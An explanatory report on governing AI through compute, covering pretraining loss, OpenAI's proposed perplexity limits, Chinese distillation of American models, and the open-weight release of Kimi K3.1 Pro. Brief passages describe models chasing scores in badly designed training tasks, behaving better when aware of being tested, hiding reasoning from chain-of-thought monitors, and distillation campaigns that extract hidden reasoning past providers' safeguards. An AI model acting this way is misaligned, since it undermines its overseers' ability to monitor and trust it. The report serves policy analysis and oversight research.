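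The index also calls for some caution. According to a summary by hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. A test set with more math and code would probably favor reasoning models more, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for the choice of tests to explain.

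A more important limit of the table for compute monitoring is that equal loss doesn't mean equal training compute. OpenAI has not said how many operations it spent on reinforcement learning for o1 or o3. If the number was large, an inspector who counted every training operation would have noticed, and only an inspector who counted just pretraining would have been misled. So it matters a good deal how the law counts training done after pretraining.

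### When the gain arrived, and whether it lasted

According to Epoch AI, the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI did not release a preview of o1 until September of that year.

The explanation is more convincing when the models are separated by company. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models did not speed up this way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. METR mostly credits AI research assistants for Anthropic's recent acceleration, but nostalgebraist suspects it happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI. Each company sped up once, by about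 the same factor, and nobody credits AI research assistants for the 2024 jump, because they were not yet good enough then.

thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Cotra and Denain find that loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast as before. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's newest internal model, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Pretraining loss was therefore a very poor guide to progress for about two years, but it has since become a better one.

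Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but grants that the code sample is small. Anthropic's separately measured curve makes an artifact less likely, at least for the drop at the end.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI published its losses partly to support a proposal by Pachocki. He wants AI developers to adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He wants the condition for crossing a limit to be concrete, such as having a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions.

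His argument is that pretraining builds a general intelligence whose abilities nobody can predict in detail, while later methods draw out abilities that are already latent in it. New kinds of ability have appeared as the loss fell:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | What appeared, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | productive use of written reasoning |
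| about 0.76 | groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

He thinks AI could start producing major advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. A limit on perplexity would apply whether people or machines made the advances.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. They called perplexity "our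 closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. They said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its competitors were being as careful.

The essay leaves out most of what an enforceable agreement would need. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Outsiders also can't check the figures, because they come from OpenAI's private code.

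Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, but manageable. Developers cut text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, which changes its average loss on the same text. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that developers report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the original text. Microsoft has tested its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and thezvi considers the comparison direct because the two companies cut text in the same way.

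### Kaplan's objections and OpenAI's position

Kaplan bases his main objection on his table. If developers had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.88, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

He also expects companies to game the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people target it, and IT之家 reports that Kaplan considers pretraining loss especially easy to manipulate. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and move some ordinary text prediction into a later stage under another name. Pachocki acknowledges that newer methods can blur the boundary between stages.

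Limiting pretraining could also affect safety. A company barred from improving its pretraining has good reason to do more reinforcement learning, and a badly designed task can teach a model to chase a score by any available means. Kaplan pointed to automated tests of misaligned behavior, in which Anthropic's larger models did better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower is better. He added that models have also become more aware of being tested and may behave better for that reason, which weakens this evidence considerably. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that developers could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

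OpenAI had conceded the main objection before Kaplan made it. Pachocki's essay lists advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of perplexity and says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without lowering a model's loss. Both OpenAI essays call for other measurements too. The remaining dispute is over which measure should come first. Pachocki favors perplexity because reinforcement learning can only draw out what pretraining has put in, so a limit on pretraining would eventually limit everything else. The bits-per-attempt arithmetic gives this some support, since a model needs a fair chance of success before it can learn from its attempts. But o3 shows how far a developer can go on the same pretraining before any such limit appears, and nobody has shown where the limit is. thezvi adds that loss and mathematical ability improved together at OpenAI in 2026,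 but so did nearly everything else, which makes it hard to tell how much of the ability came from the lower loss.

Kaplan's evidence on monitoring partly supports OpenAI's position. He accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked to. If better pretraining makes models harder to monitor, a limit on pretraining addresses that problem directly, even if it tracks capability badly. Kaplan answers that developers can strengthen the separate models that watch for misbehavior as the monitored models get larger.

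Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead of relying on one limit: capability tests after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He also proposes that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Diario TI reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days and wants the law to require it. Amodei nevertheless welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure.

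Both companies' plans rely on testing the finished or partly finished model, not on counting chips. Testing requires access to the model, which satellite images and sales records can't provide.

### Chips at run time

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that pretraining scale suited regulators because the chips and energy used in a large run roughly predicted the model's capability. Capability gains at run time weaken that prediction. They might also create a new tie to hardware, because longer reasoning requires more chips each time someone uses the model.

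The number of chips needed depends on the number of answers. The figures below again assume 100 billion parameters in use and 400 trillion useful operations per second from an H100. The real numbers would be higher, because chips usually achieve less than that when generating text and very long texts need extra operations.

| Demand | Short answers (1,000 tokens) | Long answers (100,000 tokens) |
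|---|---|---|
| One answer | half a second on one chip | 50 seconds on one chip |
| One million answers | 6 days on one chip | 90 days on 6 or 7 chips |
| One billion answers a day | about 5,800 chips | about 580,000 chips |

Giving a billion long answers a day would take far more hardware than the 32,000 chips that can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in ninety days. Lennart Heim, who has written on governing AI through compute, has argued that access to chips therefore still matters after training, because whoever has more of them can run more copies of a model and let each one work longer. On this view, chip controls limit how much a country or company can do with AI even when they fail to stop it from obtaining a capable model.

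The middle row is less reassuring, because a million long answers would be plenty for a group that wanted help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and seven chips fit inside one server. Compute monitoring can therefore detect AI work on the scale of an economy, but it has almost no chance of detecting a small group with one dangerous project. The group would still need a capable model, so control over the weights matters more for this kind of risk.

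Ord argued in 2025 that the effect on governance depends on when the extra inference happens. If it happens mainly when customers use a model, a thief who copies the weights gains less, because good answers still require a lot of hardware. In that case, the first AI systems to match human workers would be few and expensive to run. Thresholds based on training compute would lose much of their purpose, and developers would have less need for enormous single data centers, because separate answers can be produced in different buildings.

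The consequences are less clear if developers use the extra inference during training. A developer can have a model work at length on many problems, keep the best answers and train the next model on them. The new model can then produce similar answers with much less computation. The developer needs the chips for this only once, in its own data centers. Anyone who later obtains the weights gets the improvement without repeating that work.

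## Moonshot, DeepSeek and training on another developer's answers

In distillation, a developer trains its model, the student, on the outputs of another model, the teacher. If the teacher belongs to a competitor, the developer can benefit from reinforcement learning that the competitor paid for. US officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Much of the argument concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. According to the Russian news site The Insider, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

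Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, and about how much capability they gain from it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The student has usually finished pretraining. Its developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, and throws out answers that are wrong or badly written. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pretraining.

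A developer that runs the teacher model itself can train a student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Before each token, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, for example 60 percent to "so", 30 percent to "therefore" and 10 percent to "hence". A student trained on these probabilities gets all three numbers at once, and its error is −Σ p(v) log q(v), where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. A student trained on the written answer gets only the token the teacher chose. If that token is "so", the student's error is −log q("so"). The two errors are equal on average if the teacher picks tokens according to its probabilities, so a student can learn the same thing from written answers but needs more of them.

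Commercial AI services mostly return text, so a company that distills a competitor's model normally works from written answers. The most useful answers include the model's reasoning. The company's own model can learn from every token of a correct 10,000-token solution, whereas an attempt at the same problem in reinforcement learning gives it at most one bit of information.

Hindustan Times reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The teacher can also reduce the computing that the student's own reinforcement learning requires, because a student that has been trained on good solutions succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. The teacher can write practice tasks and grade those attempts as well.

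### What the student's count leaves out

Suppose a teacher model uses 500 billion parameters per token and took 10^26 operations to train. It writes 50 billion tokens of answers to train a student model with 30 billion parameters. Suppose also that the student was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Generating the answers takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six.

| Work | Calculation | Operations | Whose chips |
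|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | given | 10^26 | teacher's developer |
| Writing the answers | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^10) | 5 × 10^22 | teacher's developer or its cloud provider |
| Pretraining the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 2.7 × 10^24 | student's developer |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^10) | 9 × 10^21 | student's developer |

The student's total is about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, far below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Distillation adds only a third of one percent, which three H100s could perform in ninety days. The total includes none of the teacher's 10^26 operations. The 5 × 10^22 operations used to write the answers take place in another company's data centers, among millions of ordinary customer requests. A regulator would add them to the student's total only if its rules counted synthetic data.

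Pretraining the student takes 300 times as many operations as training it on the answers, so a company that wants to distill still needs a good pretrained model. If it downloads one, its own computation is only 9 × 10^21 operations. But if it wants a student close to the frontier, it has to pretrain a very large model itself.

### Experiments with a known teacher

DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, ran the best-known comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which was built on a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, to produce 800,000 training examples. They trained several smaller models on these examples without reinforcement learning, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. For comparison, they gave another copy of the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math, code and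 science problems.

| Test (percent correct) | Student trained on R1's answers | Same model with its own reinforcement learning | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest math) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (easier math) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

The student won every comparison and came fairly close to a teacher with about twenty times as many parameters. Training it also took little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption), one pass over them took about 8 × 10^20 operations, which a server of eight H100s could perform in three days. But the student never matched its teacher, and DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger pretrained models and more reinforcement learning.

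Hindustan Times cites a study, published in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The R1 experiment used the same number of examples, so the study probably tested one of the same student models and should not count as separate evidence that the method works.

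Other groups have found gains from fewer examples. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a small number of teacher-written examples can improve a model more than reinforcement learning does, apparently because the model learns habits such as trying a second approach and noticing its own uncertainty. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student model trained on 448,000 examples beat Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size, on a programming test.

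Some evidence also suggests that distillation can extend the range of problems a student can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares versions of one 7-billion-parameter model by how many problems each solves at least once in a given number of attempts. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The version distilled from R1 solved considerably more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested, so it could solve problems that the original practically never did.

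The size of distillation's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's experiment, in which distillation averaged 71.55 and reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.45, with a similar one by the French developer Mistral, in which the averages were 60.71 and 58.91. Better reinforcement learning can reverse the order. At 32 billion parameters, a model trained with a later method outperformed the one distilled from R1, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Distillation is therefore a cheap way to acquire reasoning skill that another developer already has, but a company with enough chips and a good method can develop that skill without it.

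### What Anthropic and OpenAI counted

In these experiments, the researchers knew exactly which answers the student model had learned from. Nobody outside Moonshot knows this about Kimi K3. The strongest evidence is the number of requests that reached American models, which the companies running those models can count from their own records.

Anthropic gave its first figures in February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to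 that model within a day.

The numbers had grown a great deal by September, when the company published Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages in this table come from dividing its totals by the number of days:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
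| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are almost thirty times the number of examples in the R1 experiment. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, the answers would total 46 billion tokens, close to the 50 billion in the worked example.

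Not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic reports that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training. Other companies used Claude to grade answers, clean up data or write software for their research. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account details and similar records that outsiders can't inspect. It also competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips. Anthropic is probably right about who sent the requests, since several kinds of record linked them to the same companies, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much any model improved.

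OpenAI's evidence is much thinner. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models, and links the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The main activity was 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. K3 had already been released by then, so these requests can't have contributed to it. They could have helped with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but 16,000 examples are only 2 percent of the number DeepSeek used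 to train its small students.

### What officials and unnamed sources allege

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3, using an internal platform built for distilling American models, and that it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Dir.bg's *Разследване*, a Bulgarian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that he gave no concrete evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury did not explain what these were. Moonshot denied making K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

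Anthropic's report only partly supports Kratsios. It attributes a large campaign to Moonshot, but the Moonshot campaigns it describes targeted Opus models. The attempt on Fable that it describes in detail was by Zhipu, which gave up when Fable's safeguards degraded the results.

The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, analyzed K3's answers statistically and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This would be expected if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, but K3 could also have picked it up from the many conversations with Claude on the web, which any developer might collect by accident. The finding also doesn't show whether the answers came from Fable or an older model, or how much K3 learned from them.

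The US government made its formal accusation on September 8, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the six companies the advisory names: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and Moonshot had used American models since at least mid-2025 to improve Kimi's coding and mathematics. They also disputed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million because, like the compute count, it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

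The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also said it can reduce the need for compute, electricity and basic research, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. The R1 experiment supports the claim about compute. The claim that distillation is the core of their strategy is much stronger, and a token count isn't enough to establish it.

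In October, the technology publication The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also reported that DeepSeek had done the same for its V4.1-Flash update. The Indian Express, which carried the story, said none of the three companies had immediately responded.

In November, Reuters reported on evidence from more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents written by Chinese organizations. The Straits Times carried the article as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and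 GPT-4o to write training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then use it in training repeatedly.

Documents like these are good evidence that the practice is common, because the people who did the work described it openly. But most of the projects are small and specialized, and the documents don't establish how Moonshot built a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

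### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, thinks the dates rule out Kratsios's account. He told TechCrunch that Fable had been open to the public only since July 1, and that nobody could generate that much data, train a model on it and release the model within two weeks. Counting from Fable's first release in June adds only a few weeks. His argument is convincing against the claim that Moonshot made K3 mainly by copying Fable, but it doesn't rule out help from older Claude models, which Moonshot had already been using for months.

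Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation is becoming less important because a model near the frontier needs sophisticated reinforcement learning, which takes enormous amounts of compute. His newsletter, Interconnects, concluded that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree" and credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and model design. The R1 experiment supports his view insofar as every student model performed worse than its teacher. But a company that relies heavily on reinforcement learning can also rely heavily on another company's model, using it to prepare its own model for that training, write the tasks and grade the results. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader.

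Sources also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese AI as a whole. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese AI is about three to six months behind the best American models. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

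That would make distillation worth somewhat less than three to six months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as in the 2025 estimate used earlier, making up for that delay would take at most about 1.6 to 2.4 times as much training compute. This rough conversion leaves out growth in training runs, so the true factor may be larger, but it is far below the ratio of 11,000 between the teacher's training and the distillation step in the worked example. A small student can get most of its reasoning skill from a teacher with very little compute, while a developer near the frontier still has to do most of the training itself.

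Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. The computing requirements support this argument only when the model being trained is large. Moonshot needed many chips to pretrain K3, wherever its training data came from, but a group satisfied with a smaller model could download one and train it on another model's answers with a few servers.

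### China's defense and ByteDance's ban

Chinese officials reject the accusation of theft. Beijing had called similar complaints from American companies "groundless" before the September advisory, according to The Insider. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told US officials that distillation was standard practice. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, Reuters reported.

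Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their contracts. American companies also use it on competitors. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, according to Dir.bg. Hindustan Times notes that few Chinese researchers see anything wrong in training on American models, since the American developers built those models on text they took freely from the internet. These points do not address the complaint that companies used false identities and stolen payment details to get the models' answers.

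Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese parent company ByteDance, told its AI division in July that it could not distill other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, The Information reported that ByteDance also wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The newsletter adds that ByteDance had banned distillation of closed models since 2023, after distilling from OpenAI's.

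Zhang acknowledged that the policy was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is some of the better evidence that distillation matters, because Zhang had seen its drawbacks and benefits firsthand and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. But it is one executive's judgment about one company, and ByteDance differs from Moonshot and DeepSeek in many other ways. Zhang's argument for the ban is consistent with the experiments, in which the student model approached its teacher's performance but did not exceed it.

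### What developers can do about it

Anthropic uses programs to detect patterns typical of distillation, such as thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. It tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts so that it can ban them together, and it requires some users to prove who they are. It shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. It has also begun to charge for requests refused as suspected distillation, which makes failed attempts expensive. OpenAI added checks that hold back output that might reveal hidden reasoning. The US agencies suggested that providers vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, or quietly switch suspicious users to a weaker model.

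Each of these measures can also affect honest customers, and Anthropic expects a substantial cost. It might give up about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. In October, the company said that its new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, but warned that the effect might not last.

Anthropic can measure this reduction only in the activity it detects, so the figure would be too high if a distiller has learned to look like an ordinary customer. Even a 90 percent cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, and a 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in the R1 experiment. Cuts of this size could seriously slow a company trying to match the newest American model across many skills, but they would do much less to stop someone who wants a small model that reasons well about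 one subject.

A model trained on another model's answers doesn't inherit that model's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. General reasoning skill carries over to them, so a filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not be enough to prevent this.

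The most useful records of distillation for a government are the account logs of companies that sell access to teacher models. Chip registries and satellite images can help find a developer that pretrains a large student model, but they don't show where its training data came from. The logs are useful only while the teacher stays on its developer's servers. Moonshot has published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone can use that model as a teacher on their own chips without leaving such records.

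## Kimi K3.1 Pro and models released as files

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on October 23, 2026, and posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on November 4, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. For the twelve days in between, anyone who wanted to use the model had to send requests to Moonshot's servers, so the company could log every request, refuse it, ban the account behind it or change how the model responded. Now it can do so only for customers who still use its servers.

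K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to the Moonshot statement on which The Tribune based *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' multi-step tasks, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

### What a downloader holds

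The download consists mainly of 2.8 trillion numbers. The model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the commands for running it. With the free program vLLM, it takes only two commands, one to install the program and one to start the model. The model can also run on chips other than Nvidia's. Huawei had adapted its Ascend chips to run K3.1 Pro by the day the weights came out, according to IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026).

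The files take up 1.56 terabytes, the same as K3's, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) by the cloud company Spheron. They fit on a two-terabyte drive made for home computers. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. Anyone who has a copy can make another that works just as well.

People who download a model usually don't get what they would need to repeat its training. Mozilla counted 16 notable open-weight releases up to September 2026 and found that none included the data recipe, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

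Moonshot's license allows use, modification and redistribution, with two conditions. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement, and a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Moonshot can probably enforce these conditions because they apply to companies large enough to find and sue, but it has no comparable way to find a small group that runs the model privately. The license's legal basis is also uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarized in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

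If Moonshot discovers a dangerous flaw, it can fix the version on its own servers and publish new files, but it can't make anyone install them. Deleting the Hugging Face page would leave every existing copy working. Barnett therefore rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

### One server against thousands of chips

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of it in the fast memory attached to its chips. K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 2.8 trillion have to be ready. Memory therefore determines the smallest machine that can run it:

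- At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter: 2.8 × 10^12 × 2 = 5.6 terabytes
- At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter: 2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 1.4 terabytes
- Five Nvidia B300 chips with 288 gigabytes each: 1.44 terabytes

By this calculation, five chips would barely hold the model. The real files are larger than 1.4 terabytes, partly because Moonshot stores some parameters at 16 bits, as a user explains in *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*. The files total 1,560 gigabytes and each chip holds 288, so the weights alone need six chips. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

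In practice, data centers buy these chips in servers of eight. The table combines figures from *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, which sells access to K3; *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account; and *Kimi-K3*, NVIDIA's setup instructions. All three describe K3, whose files are the same size as K3.1 Pro's.

| Hardware | Total memory | Can it run the model? |
|---|---|---|
| One server, 8 B200 chips | 1,536 gigabytes | No, the weights alone are too large |
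| One server, 8 B300 chips | 2,304 gigabytes | Yes |
| Two servers, 16 H200 chips | 2,256 gigabytes | Yes |
| Four servers, 32 H200 chips | 4,512 gigabytes | Yes, Nvidia's own setup for one copy |

Spheron has run K3.1 Pro on a single server with eight B300 chips. Mozilla's setup for K3 lists 64 or more chips, but a company serving heavy traffic needs far more hardware than a single user does.

Training takes hardware of a different order. Suppose Moonshot pretrained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption but a plausible one for a model of this size:

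6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.9 × 10^25 operations

That is about 6,000 H100s for ninety days, not counting the extra post-training. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the sixteen H200s in the table are a fair comparison. Running one copy takes about one chip for every 375 used in training. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, the training cluster draws almost 8 megawatts and the two servers running the model draw about 20 kilowatts. Barnett gives a wider gap for frontier models, with 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train one and only a few to run it.

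### Making the model smaller

Developers and users shrink models in three main ways. One is to store each parameter in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and four bits only 16, so every parameter gets rounded. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory to a quarter, and models still work surprisingly well. But K3 is already this compact because Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights, and Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud company, warns that rounding further usually makes a model noticeably worse.

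Even so, the chip-rental site Vast offers 1-bit and 2-bit versions that fit on one server, on its page *Kimi K3*. The parameters would take up 0.7 terabytes at exactly 2 bits each and 0.35 terabytes at exactly 1 bit, although such versions usually keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Even 0.35 terabytes would fill the memory of eleven 32-gigabyte gaming cards.

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. In a mixture-of-experts model, the obvious candidates are experts that the router seldom picks. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token. Deleting half of the experts would nearly halve the files. The model may then lose whatever those experts were good at, such as an uncommon language or a specialized field, and a test of common skills might not reveal the loss. A group interested in a single subject might not mind losing the others.

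The remaining way is to train a separate small model, often by distillation. @IT reports that Alibaba released Qwen 3.8-Max in versions with 27 billion and 2.4 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller version takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card. The loss in capability can be large. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fit on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fit on one chip scored 23 points below.

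The newest estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from August 2025, is that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson made the estimate by comparing models that fit on a consumer graphics card with earlier frontier models of equal performance. If it still holds, somebody with a good gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model about as capable as the best of December 2025. That is far from certain, because the estimate is sixteen months old and Mozilla's 23-point gap can't be converted into months to check this.

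### How far open-weight models trail

The largest open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, put the best of them about three months behind. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he counts the days between the public release of a model's weights and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a fixed version of Artificial Analysis's index.

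| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
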